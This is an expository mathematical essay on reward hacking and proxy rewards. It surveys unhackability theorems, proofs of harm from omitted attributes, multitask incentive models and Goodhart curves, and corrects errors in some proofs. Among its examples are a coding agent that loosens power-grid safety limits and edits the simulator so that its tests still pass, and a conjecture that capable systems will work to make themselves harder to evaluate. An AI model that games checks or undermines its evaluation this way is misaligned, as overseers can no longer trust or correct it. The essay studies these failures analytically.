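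Skalse and colleagues can defend the definition on the grounds that little is known about which policies an optimizer will visit, and Corollary 2 rules out the most obvious way of relaxing it. The proof of Theorem 1 gives another reason by showing that the reversals need not involve elaborate behaviour far from anything the system would learn. If a non-trivial proxy is not equivalent to the true reward, then any policy that takes all actions with positive probability can be changed slightly so that its proxy return rises and its true return falls. No such policy is a safe starting point if the optimizer can change it in any direction.

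Every policy has a harmful step next to it, but harm is not necessarily likely at every step, because an optimizer does not step in just any direction. From the base policy in the three-answer example, about 30% of the directions that raise the proxy return lower the true return. The other 70% or so raise both, and these include the direction in which the proxy rises most steeply.

Experiments also show that optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always end badly. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others, who trained systems on hand-built proxies in several environments and found reward hacking in five of the nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, given some care.

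They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The dimension count supports the claim that they are hackable, at least when every policy is available. The claim that they cannot be safely optimized goes further than the theorem, which proves that a harmful step exists but not that training will take it. More modestly, they advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deploying it. The theorem does show that an imperfect proxy's resemblance to the true reward cannot by itself guarantee safety along every path through an open set of policies. They write that preventing hacking requires restricting the policies a system can adopt, controlling how it optimizes, or not optimizing a reward at all.

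## Unhackable proxies on restricted sets of policies

Theorem 1 applies only to policy sets that contain an open set. No finite set does, which rules out the cleaning robot's eight policies and the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues were surprised to reach the opposite conclusion. Their Theorem 2 states that for any true reward and any finite policy set in which at least two policies have different occupancy measures, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward but not equivalent to it. A 2026 paper found a gap in the proof and closed it by adding a condition.

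### Turning the reward until two policies tie

The proof changes the true reward gradually into its negative, which reverses every strict preference. Returns are dot products of rewards with occupancy measures, so they change continuously along the way, and the order of two policies can't reverse without their returns first being equal. A finite set has finitely many pairs of policies, so there is a first point at which some strict preference of the true reward becomes a tie. The proxy is the reward at that point. The true reward and the proxy are unhackable because no strict preference has reversed by then, and they are not equivalent because at least one strict preference has become a tie.

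The proxy might still be trivial if all the policies tie at once. This always happens on the straight path from a reward to its negative, because that path passes through the zero reward. The proof therefore needs a path that avoids the trivial rewards.

We can draw such a path for the three deterministic answers. Adding a constant to all rewards changes no ranking, so we can fix the reward for A at 0. Every reward function is then a point in a plane, with the reward for B on the horizontal axis and the reward for C on the vertical axis. The true reward is at (1, 0.2), its negative is at (−1, −0.2), and the only trivial reward is the origin, halfway between them. Rotating the true reward around the origin takes it to its negative without passing through the trivial reward.

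The true reward points about 11° above the horizontal axis. If we turn it anticlockwise, we reach the first tie at 45°, where B and C have the same reward, giving the proxy (0, 1, 1). If we turn it clockwise, we reach the first tie at 0°, where A and C have the same reward, giving the proxy (0, 1, 0). These are the two simplifications from the first section. Proxies slightly beyond 45° rank C above B and are hackable, including the example's original proxy, (0, 0.9, 1), which lies at 48°.

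A full turn passes six ties, because each of the three pairs of answers ties in two opposite directions. The ties separate six sectors, one for each strict ranking of the three answers. All the rewards in one sector are equivalent on the deterministic policies. The designer therefore has far more choice than in Theorem 1, where the proxy had to score C at exactly 20% of the way from A to B. Here, any proxy that ranks B above C and C above A is equivalent to the true reward. Theorem 2 adds the proxies on the two borders of this sector. If the true reward lies on a border, as (0, 1, 1) does, then the rewards in both neighboring sectors are unhackable too, because breaking a tie reverses no strict preference.

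### The missing condition

Suppose the policy set contains only two policies, and the true reward ranks one above the other. A proxy that ranks them the same way is equivalent, one that ranks them the opposite way is hackable, and one that ranks them equally is trivial. These are the only possibilities, even though the two policies may well have different occupancy measures, which is all the original theorem requires.

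*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, each policy has a position c on the line, and its return under a given reward is a constant plus c times a slope. A reward with a positive slope ranks the policies by position, one with a negative slope ranks them in reverse, and one with a slope of zero ties them all. Two non-trivial rewards therefore rank the policies either identically or in opposite orders, so the only unhackable proxies are the trivial and equivalent ones. Adding more policies on the same line doesn't change this. In the three-answer example, the set could contain "always A", "always B" and a thousand different mixtures of the two, and it would still have no other unhackable proxy.

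The mistake in the original proof is in the step that finds a path around the trivial rewards. A reward R is trivial on two policies with occupancy measures F and F′ if F · R and F′ · R equal the same number c. Skalse and colleagues counted these as two independent equations and concluded that the trivial rewards have at least two dimensions fewer than the space of all rewards. But c can be any number, so only one equation remains, (F − F′) · R = 0. With just two policies, the trivial rewards form a hyperplane with the true reward on one side and its negative on the other, so every path between them crosses it.

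Three policies that are not on one line give two independent differences, and so two equations that every trivial reward must satisfy. The trivial rewards then have at least two dimensions fewer than the whole space, so a path can avoid them, as you can walk around a pole but not around an endless wall. The rest of the original proof works without changes.

The 2026 paper calls the omission minor, which is clearly right for deterministic policies. Their occupancy measures are corners of the convex set of all occupancy measures, and no line passes through three corners of a convex set. So a set of deterministic policies is excluded only if it has fewer than three different occupancy measures.

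*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that Theorem 2 has no counterpart for errors about transitions. Its counterexample has two states and two actions. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and it earns 1 for taking action 0 in state 0 or action 1 in state 1. Of the three policies, one always takes the rewarded action and has return 1/(1 − γ), one never does and has return 0, and one always takes action 0. The third policy's return is strictly between the other two whatever the transitions are. The policies therefore have the same ranking under every transition model, so no non-equivalent pair of models exists. This failure of the theorem is harmless, because an agent using even a badly wrong world model would rank these policies correctly. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite policy sets have a non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models that is safe.

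### Four policies in two states

The two-state environment from the first section, in which action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1, illustrates Theorem 2 for a system that acts over time. The proxy is the reward function from that section, which gives 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for leaving it, 1 for staying in state 1 and 2 for leaving it. The true reward is the same except that it gives 1.2 for staying in state 1. π₀₁ denotes the policy that takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and the other policies are named in the same way.

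| Policy | What it does | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ | always goes to state 0 | 1 | 1 |
| π₀₁ | stays where it starts | 1 | 1.2 |
| π₁₁ | always goes to state 1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| π₁₀ | changes state at every step | 5 | 5 |

The last row, for instance, averages two equally likely cases. If the agent starts in state 0, it earns 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, worth 16/3 when γ is 0.5. If it starts in state 1, it earns 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on, worth 14/3. The average is 5.

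The proxy ranks π₀₀ and π₀₁ equally and otherwise orders the four policies as the true reward does. It is therefore a non-trivial simplification of the true reward, and the two reward functions are an unhackable pair on these policies.

Four policies can be strictly ranked in 24 ways. Skalse and colleagues wrote a program that finds every ranking some reward function can produce, and it found only 12 for this environment. For example, no reward function can rank both π₀₀ and π₁₁ above both π₀₁ and π₁₀. An equal mixture of π₀₀ and π₁₁ has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of π₀₁ and π₁₀ with weights 3/4 and 1/4, so the two mixtures must have the same return, which is 2 under the proxy.

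The number 12 comes from the same turning argument as before. With two states and two actions, the occupancy measures lie in a plane, so a non-trivial reward amounts to a direction in that plane. As the direction makes a full turn, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice. In this environment no two pairs tie in the same direction, so these 12 ties divide the turn into 12 sectors.

Every sector has two borders, so each of the 12 rankings has exactly two non-trivial simplifications. For the true reward in the table, one ties π₀₀ with π₀₁ and the other ties π₁₁ with π₁₀. No reward can tie the middle two policies, π₀₁ and π₁₁, and leave the rest of the ranking intact, even though a designer might prefer to ignore the difference between them. Any reward that gives three of the four policies the same return must also give the fourth that return.

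### When a simplification exists

The proxy from Theorem 2 may break ties that the true reward has, but a simplification may not. For this reason some true rewards have no non-trivial simplification at all, even on a finite set. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a test:

1. Sort the policies into groups with equal true returns.
2. In each group, choose one policy and subtract its occupancy measure from those of the others.
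3. Count how many of the resulting differences, taken over all groups, are linearly independent. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when this number is at most the dimension of the set of occupancy measures minus 2.

As before, the proof rotates the true reward toward its negative, but it uses only rewards that preserve every existing tie. A reward preserves a tie between two policies if its dot product with the difference of their occupancy measures is zero, so each linearly independent difference reduces the dimension of the space of available rewards by one. The rotation must avoid the trivial reward, which requires at least two dimensions. If only one dimension remains, the only available rewards are multiples of the true reward, and none of these is a non-trivial simplification.

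Skalse and colleagues call the theorem "opaque", but the general idea is that simplification fails when the true reward already ties many pairs of policies and those pairs differ in many different ways. Pairs that differ in the same way count only once. They give the example of an obstacle that an agent can pass on either side before doing something else. Suppose the two sides are equally good and equally long, and the agent then goes to one of three goals with different values. There are six policies and three ties, but passing on the left differs from passing on the right by the same occupancies each time, so the three ties count as one difference. The six occupancy measures span three dimensions (one for the side and two for the goal), and 1 is at most 3 − 2, so a simplification exists, such as one that values two of the goals equally. With only two goals, tying them would make all the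 policies equal.

The test can give the wrong answer if "dimension" means the number of linearly independent vectors, as Skalse and colleagues define it. That number is one too high, as the following check, which is in neither paper, shows. In the three-answer example, let the true reward be (0, 1, 1), so that B and C tie. The deterministic policies have the occupancy measures (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are linearly independent, so the dimension would be 3. The tie between B and C gives one difference, and 1 is at most 3 − 2, so a non-trivial simplification should exist according to the test. But a simplification would have to keep B and C tied and also tie one of them with A. All three would then have the same return, making the simplification trivial.

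The answer is correct if "dimension" means the dimension of the affine hull, the smallest flat space that contains all the occupancy measures. The affine hull of three points that are not on one line is a plane, so the dimension is 2. Since 1 is greater than 2 − 2, no non-trivial simplification exists. The mistake is the same as in Theorem 2, because the larger count includes a direction that only shifts all the returns by the same amount.

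The two-state environment confirms this. The proxy with returns 1, 1, 3 and 5 has one tie, and the four occupancy measures lie in a plane but include three linearly independent vectors. By the test as printed, this proxy could be simplified further. But the paper's list of possible rankings contains no such simplification, because every nontrivial ranking on it has at most one tie.

Corollary 3 of the paper needs the same correction. Under the original statement, a reward without ties has a non-trivial simplification whenever there are at least two policies. With exactly two policies, the only simplification gives them equal value, so it is trivial. The corollary holds if the occupancy measures are not all on one line.

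The cleaning robot shows how the two theorems differ. If the owner values all three rooms equally, cleaning any one room ties with cleaning any other, so a simplification would have to value the rooms equally too. It would then be either a positive multiple of the true reward, which is equivalent to it, or zero, which is trivial, so no simplification exists. Yet this true reward has an unhackable proxy, [1, 1, 0] from earlier, which breaks some of those ties.

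### Adding a little randomness

The proxy in the two-state environment is no longer safe if policies can be even slightly random. One such policy always takes action 0 in state 1, and in state 0 takes action 1 with probability 0.02 and action 0 otherwise. The two rewards differ only in how they value staying in state 1, which this policy never does, so its return is the same under both. If x is the probability of taking action 1 in state 0, this return is 1 + 12x/(2 + x), or about 1.12 for x = 0.02.

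The proxy therefore ranks the randomized policy above π₀₁, which has a proxy return of 1. But the true return of π₀₁ is 1.2, so moving from π₀₁ to the randomized policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The same happens for any x above 0 and below about 0.034. The pair is therefore no longer unhackable, although the loss of true return in this example is small, always less than 0.2.

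Unhackability can survive some kinds of randomness. Skalse and colleagues compare two infinite policy sets that contain no open set. They draw each as a triangle whose corners are deterministic policies and whose edges are mixtures. The printed formulas for the two sets are identical, apparently by mistake, but the figure's caption indicates how the sets differ. The three-answer example can reproduce both cases.

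Suppose first that the system may either always answer B or randomize between A and C in any proportion. Under the true reward (0, 1, 0.2), "always B" returns 1 and the other policies return between 0 and 0.2. Under the proxy (0, 1, 0), "always B" returns 1 and the others return 0. The proxy ties infinitely many policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it reverses no rankings, so it is still a non-trivial simplification.

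Now suppose the system may instead randomize between B and A or between B and C. Answering B with probability 0.1 and A otherwise returns 0.1 under both rewards. Always answering C returns 0 under the proxy but 0.2 under the true reward, so the two policies form a reversal and the pair of rewards is hackable.

No other proxy would do better on this second set. B is the best answer and A the worst, so the set contains every mixture of the best and worst policies, and the earlier argument uses only those mixtures. Every unhackable proxy is therefore trivial or equivalent, just as if all policies were available, even though the set is only two edges of a triangle. This shows that an open set is sufficient but not necessary to rule out interesting unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues say they have no complete account of which infinite sets allow such proxies.

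### How much room a finite set leaves

Skalse has since written that the finite-set result is unlikely to help much in practice, because the proxy it yields is essentially a small perturbation of the true reward. The error can be large when there are few policies. With only three deterministic answers, the proxy (0, 1, 1) is unhackable even though it gives C a reward of 1 instead of 0.2. The allowable error shrinks quickly as the set grows.

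Suppose the system can randomize among the three answers, but only with probabilities that are multiples of 1/n, so the policy set is still finite. Let the proxy score A and B correctly, at 0 and 1, and give C a reward of c, where the true reward is 0.2. Compare a policy that answers B with probability i/n with one that answers C with probability j/n, where both answer A otherwise. The first policy has the higher true reward if i/j is greater than 0.2, and the higher proxy reward if i/j is greater than c. The proxy is hackable exactly when some fraction i/j, with i and j no larger than n, lies strictly between 0.2 and c.

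| Allowed probabilities | Values of c that keep the pair unhackable |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 only | 0 to 1 |
| multiples of 0.1 | about 0.167 to 0.222 |
| multiples of 0.01 | about 0.198 to 0.202 |
| any probability | exactly 0.2 |

Computers store probabilities to finite precision, so every real system technically has a finite policy set, and Theorem 2 applies to it. Judging from the table, though, the error the theorem would then allow is not much larger than the rounding error.

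Unhackability is also a demanding condition on large sets of deterministic policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, just over a million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, all returns fall between 0 and 10, so at least two policies have returns that differ by less than 0.00001. An unhackable proxy may give those two policies equal returns, but it must not reverse their order.

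Another difficulty is that the proof finds its proxy by starting from the true reward and changing it until the first tie. A designer who could do this would already have the true reward and not need a proxy. Someone who has only the proxy can't tell from the theorem whether it lies just before the first tie or, like the original proxy in the three-answer example, just beyond it.

The result is more useful when the policy set is small, for instance when a designer uses a proxy only to choose among a few finished policies. There are then only a few comparisons the proxy must not reverse, and the designer may be able to check them directly. The result doesn't help during training that adjusts action probabilities continuously, because such training searches an open set of policies, where Theorem 1 applies again.

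## Proxies that leave out part of what matters

Theorem 1 shows that an imperfect proxy misranks some pair of policies, but not that a system trained on the proxy ends up with the worse one. Other results concern the outcome of optimization when a proxy leaves out something the designers value. They describe what happens to the missing part while a capable system optimizes the rest.

### Attributes that share a resource

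*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of numbers called attributes. Its example is a system that recommends posts to users, with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility U serves as the true reward and increases with every attribute. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

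The system has limited resources, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Once the resources run out, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the system take any continuous path through the feasible states, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if it has no upper bound.

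If the system settles in one state, every omitted attribute must be at its lower bound there. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This argument doesn't apply to the cleaning robot, because cleaning the attic doesn't make a neglected kitchen dirtier.

For an example with two attributes, let x be engagement and y the well-being of the community. They compete for space on the page, so x + y ≤ 4, and the true utility is

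U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ.

Each additional unit of an attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The proxy is x alone, and the system starts at x = 0 and y = 4.

| Engagement x (the proxy) | Well-being y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The first two units of engagement increase U, and the next two cancel the gain. Each further unit doubles the amount that U loses to low well-being. The lower bound on y determines where engagement stops increasing. If y cannot fall below 1, the system ends at x = 3 with a utility of 1.38, which is higher than at the start. If the bound is −4, it ends with a utility of −14.

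### When every omission is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that this happens with every incomplete proxy if, for every number u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, that is, a closed and bounded one. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to an infeasible or bad state. Under this condition, optimizing any continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute ends with a true utility of u or less, however low u is, provided that the lower bound of any one omitted attribute is low enough for that proxy and that u.

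The proof starts with the acceptable states, those with a utility of at least u. They form a compact set, so the proxy has a maximum among them. From that maximum, the system can lower the omitted attribute slightly and raise one in the proxy, which gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value. The states with the highest proxy values are therefore all unacceptable, and a system that approaches those values must leave the acceptable set. In the example with u = 0, no acceptable state has an x above about 4.98, so a system that raises x to 5 has negative utility whatever path it takes.

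Conversely, if the condition fails, optimizing at least one incomplete proxy need not lower utility. Suppose utility is x + 2y, with the same limit on x + y. A proxy that counts only y would then do well, because each unit moved from x to y adds 2 to utility and removes only 1, though optimizing a proxy that counts only x would still lead to very low utility.

Diminishing returns are the typical reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource used on it, ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ. The condition holds if U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, if each sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as its attribute grows, and if the resources needed for an extra unit never drop below some positive minimum. The two-attribute example meets all these requirements.

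The paper's summary of the result, that optimization leads to "arbitrarily low overall utility", leaves out the role of the attributes' lower bounds. These bounds are fixed in any given world, and utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its lower bound. The theorem guarantees a loss of a given size only in worlds where an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The paper's recommender example doesn't fit the theorem for a related reason. Its utility is the sum of the four attributes, and its constraint is that their squares add up to at most 100. The theorem requires C to be increasing, but here pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the optimum sets each of these to about 7.1 and the other two attributes to 0. The true utility is then about 14.1, compared with a best possible value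 of 20, so the loss is limited.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model can prevent the decline if U is concave and C is convex.

One remedy is to forbid the system to change any omitted attribute. The designer then uses the true utility as the proxy, with the omitted attributes fixed at their current values. In every state the system can reach, the proxy equals the true utility, so raising one raises the other. But this restriction can prevent any improvement. In the example, the system can't raise x at all from the starting point if y is held at 4. If it had started at x = 0 and y = 2, with unused resources, it could have raised x to 2 and the utility from 0.75 to 1.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from changing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

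The other change lets a person replace the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals. This alone is not enough, since a system could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in engagement before the first check. The person can then guarantee nothing better than zero gain, by switching the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume an efficient system, one that lowers an omitted attribute only as far as doing so raises the proxy. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small efficient step that raises the proxy also raises the true utility.

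At the start of the example, the sensitivity of x is 16 times that of y, so x is the right proxy. If the person checks after every unit, the utility rises from 0.94 to 1.38 and then to 1.5, where the two sensitivities are equal and the person stops the system. If the person first checks after five units, the utility is already down to −0.03. The guarantee therefore requires people to review the system often relative to how fast it changes the world.

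Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each check, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves the others unchanged. Repeating this leads to the best feasible state. For example, if three attributes start at 0, 2 and 4 and their total must stay at 6, moving 2 from the third to the first gives 2, 2 and 2. This is optimal if all three have the same diminishing returns as before.

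These remedies are hard to apply. The model is based on the premise that nobody can list everything that matters for the system, but the person choosing the most sensitive attributes has to know how much the omitted ones currently matter. The system must also not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

### Employees paid for only some of their tasks

Economists studied a similar problem long before. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer (the principal) and an employee (the agent) whose job consists of several tasks. A bonus for one task draws effort away from others that are harder to measure. In an example from MIT Sloan, teachers paid by test scores might neglect creativity. The model explains why an employer may prefer a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist. Another remedy, described in VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström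 and the black box of the firm*, is to split the job so that one teacher earns bonuses for mathematics scores and another receives a salary for the rest.

A preprint from March 2026 applies this model to AI systems. It has five axioms:

- quality has many dimensions;
- evaluation covers only some of them;
- training really does move the system toward higher reward;
- the system's resources are limited;
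- tools interact, so that adding tools to a system multiplies the dimensions of quality.

In the preprint's model, the system maximizes a blend of the reward, with weight λ, and what the designers want, with weight 1 − λ. A lower λ means that training has instilled more of the designers' preferences. If the designers value dimension i at wᵢ and the reward pays rᵢ for it, the distortion index is

Dᵢ = (λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ) / wᵢ.

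For a dimension that the evaluation misses, rᵢ is 0 and the index is 1 − λ. The theorem is that the system puts less effort into such dimensions than would be best. A system that valued every dimension at (1 − λ)wᵢ would divide its effort in the best way, because scaling all the values equally changes no choice. Adding the reward makes only the evaluated dimensions more attractive, so they draw more effort and, because effort is limited, the others get less.

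Suppose a system has 17 hours to divide between two equally valuable tasks, the quality of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, and the reward covers only the first. With λ = 3/4 and w₁ = w₂ = r₁ = 1, the index is 1 for the first task and 0.25 for the second. The system spends 16 hours on the first and 1 on the second, for a total quality of 4 + 1 = 5, compared with 5.83 for an equal split. With λ = 1, the second task gets no hours and the total is 4.12. The loss is modest because effort cannot fall below zero, so the worst the system can do to a task is neglect it.

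The theorem holds for any training method that fits the axioms, but the axioms already contain most of the conclusion. They assume that the reward ignores some qualities, that the system responds to reward, and that effort spent on one quality isn't available for others. The formula adds a prediction of which qualities will suffer most, if someone can estimate the weights.

The preprint's treatment of overall scores is less convincing. It counts a single score as one dimension of evaluation, however sophisticated the model that produces it. But a single score can depend on every quality. If the reward in the example were the sum of both qualities, the system would divide its time equally. The distortion arises when the score gives a quality the wrong weight, and the number of scores doesn't determine the weights.

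A second proved result is that the share of quality that gets evaluated shrinks toward zero as systems gain tools. The result assumes that the evaluation budget grows only in line with the number of tools, and that most pairs of tools create a separate quality that needs its own test. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

The preprint also conjectures that above some level of capability, a system will start to spend resources on making itself harder to evaluate. It argues that further work on the task brings diminishing returns, so manipulating the evaluation eventually yields more. The proof is incomplete because it lacks a condition that would ensure a single threshold. It also needs the assumption that a system can invest in weakening its evaluation, which doesn't follow from the five axioms.

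### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a more drastic conclusion without assuming that the proxy omits any particular attribute. The paper analyzes how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe. In its model, the policy and the environment together determine the probability of each outcome. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy without knowing the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

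Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between two baselines. The first baseline is the expected true reward of the best policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second baseline is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximizes the best reward function chosen with the same lack of knowledge. Such an agent might rearrange the world to maximize an arbitrary function of its camera images.

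Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information that a proxy must share with the true reward if the agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) · [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here q is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward there, and p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The expression in brackets is a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It grows as q approaches zero.

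A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, and is worth 1 if safe and 0 if not. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the environment makes exactly one group, chosen at random, attainable, so each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the agent's choice has a 50% chance of being safe only if the outcome the proxy ranks highest is safe in half of all the groups. Without information about which outcomes are safe, that would be true in only 1% of groups. Going from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits altogether.

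In a more concrete example from the paper, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid, and its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and more simulation tests pass. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get any code change accepted. The designers could rule out this failure once they had thought of it, but the theorem concerns how many failures they would have to rule out in advance.

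Whether that number is prohibitive depends on quantities that nobody has measured. The 2.3 million bits above fit into 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get an impossibly large figure by assuming that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of safe ones. But by their own analysis, the relevant number is how many bits it takes to identify some safe outcome. If one outcome in a million is safe, that takes about 20 bits, even if fully describing the outcome takes terabytes.

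The theorem also assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a slightly different one. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that this hardly helps, because all the outcomes in a group might be attainable or unattainable together. But it helps a lot if they are attainable independently. A group of a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, contains at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time, which cuts 1/p from a million to about 1.6.

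Limiting the agent's capability can avoid the catastrophe and still increase the true reward. Marklund and colleagues do this by penalizing the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive strength of optimization give a higher expected true reward than those policies. This requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise. Optimizing this proxy by a small amount helps on average. The proof doesn't cover a proxy with a systematic error, like the one in the three-answer example, and it gives no method for finding the right strength.

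The model also differs from current practice, where developers usually stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system would behave as if it were maximizing a fixed objective.

### What each model takes for granted

| | Agent | Environment | What the proxy lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | reaches the highest feasible proxy value by any path | a resource limit forces trade-offs | whole attributes |
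| Multitask model for AI | maximizes a blend of the reward and the designers' values | effort is limited | a reward for some qualities |
| Marklund and colleagues | knows the environment and picks the best policy for the proxy | unknown when the designer fixes the proxy | enough information about the true reward |

The conclusions differ mainly in how bad the outcome can get, which depends in each case on an assumption about the environment. In the multitask model, the system can only neglect a task, so the work is worse than it could be but still worth having. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the omitted attributes to fall far below their starting values. Marklund and colleagues assume that most of the outcomes a capable agent could bring about are much worse than the present. Applying either of the two more severe results to a real system requires knowing how much damage the system can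 do, which can't be determined from the proxy alone.

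## How true reward rises and then falls in Markov decision processes, and when to stop

In the engagement example of the previous section, true utility rose for the first two units of engagement and then fell, a pattern called a Goodhart curve. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Markov decision processes, where a proxy can cover every state and action and still score some of them wrongly. They explain the curve by the geometry of occupancy measures and use this explanation to derive a rule for when to stop optimizing. The only information the rule requires about the true reward is an upper bound on the angle between it and the proxy.

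### Policies as points in a polytope

In a finite environment, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, like a polygon or a cube, in any number of dimensions. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. In the three-answer example, the polytope is a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at the corners. In the two-state environment from the earlier sections, it is a kite with π₁₀ and π₀₁ at the ends of its axis of symmetry.

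The deterministic policies are enough to span the whole shape because every policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs. If a policy randomizes, some deterministic policy uses only actions that it also takes. We can subtract a multiple of the deterministic policy's occupancy measure from the original, making the multiple as large as possible without leaving any number negative. At least one number then becomes zero. The remainder, scaled back up, still satisfies the linear equations for occupancy measures, so it is the occupancy measure of a policy that randomizes among fewer actions. Repeating this a finite number of times leaves the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, so the original is a weighted average of that one and the ones subtracted.

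Since the return is a dot product, maximizing a reward means going as far as possible in one fixed direction without leaving the polytope. This is a linear program, and at least one corner is always optimal.

### The angle between two rewards

Potential shaping can't affect any ranking, so Karwowski and colleagues remove it from rewards before comparing them. They do this by projecting each reward onto the flat space that contains the polytope.

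For a single choice, projecting a reward means subtracting its average from each value. The proxy (0, 0.9, 1) becomes (−0.633, 0.267, 0.367), and the true reward (0, 1, 0.2) becomes (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2).

The projected angle θ between two nontrivial rewards is the angle between their projections. A trivial reward projects to zero, so it has no direction. The angle is zero exactly when the rewards are equivalent, and 180° when they rank all policies in opposite orders. In the three-answer example, the dot product of the projections is 0.34 and their lengths are 0.779 and 0.748, so cos θ = 0.583 and θ = 54.3°.

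This angle explains why, in the discussion of Theorem 1, about 30% of the directions that raise the proxy return from the base policy also lower the true return. Directions that raise the proxy return span 180°, and those that also lower the true return span 54.3° of that.

### Why the true return turns

Steepest ascent always moves the occupancy measure in the available direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path. In the interior of the polytope, every direction is available, and the proxy return rises fastest in the direction of the projected proxy. If θ is below 90°, moving that way also raises the true return.

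Sooner or later the path reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It can't go through the face, so it turns and continues along it, in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. The new direction may point away from the true reward. In the three-answer example, the path has one turn:

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return |
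|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (base policy) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.633 | 0.400 |
| Edge | 0 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.953 | 0.579 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

At first, the system moves probability from A to B and C. Both rewards rank A last, so both returns rise. When A's probability reaches zero, the system is at the edge and can raise the proxy further only by moving probability from B to C, which gains little proxy reward and loses a lot of true reward. The direction from B to C along this edge makes an angle of 84.8° with the proxy and 139.1° with the true reward.

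A turn can also be harmless. In the two-state environment, the proxy and the true reward from the section on finite sets differ only in the reward for staying in state 1, and their projected angle is 4.3°. Steepest ascent starts from the policy that tosses a coin at every step, where the true return is 3.1. It first reaches the edge between π₁₀ and π₁₁, with a proxy return of 4.5 and a true return of 4.575. It then turns and follows the edge to π₁₀, where both returns are 5, and the true return never falls along the way.

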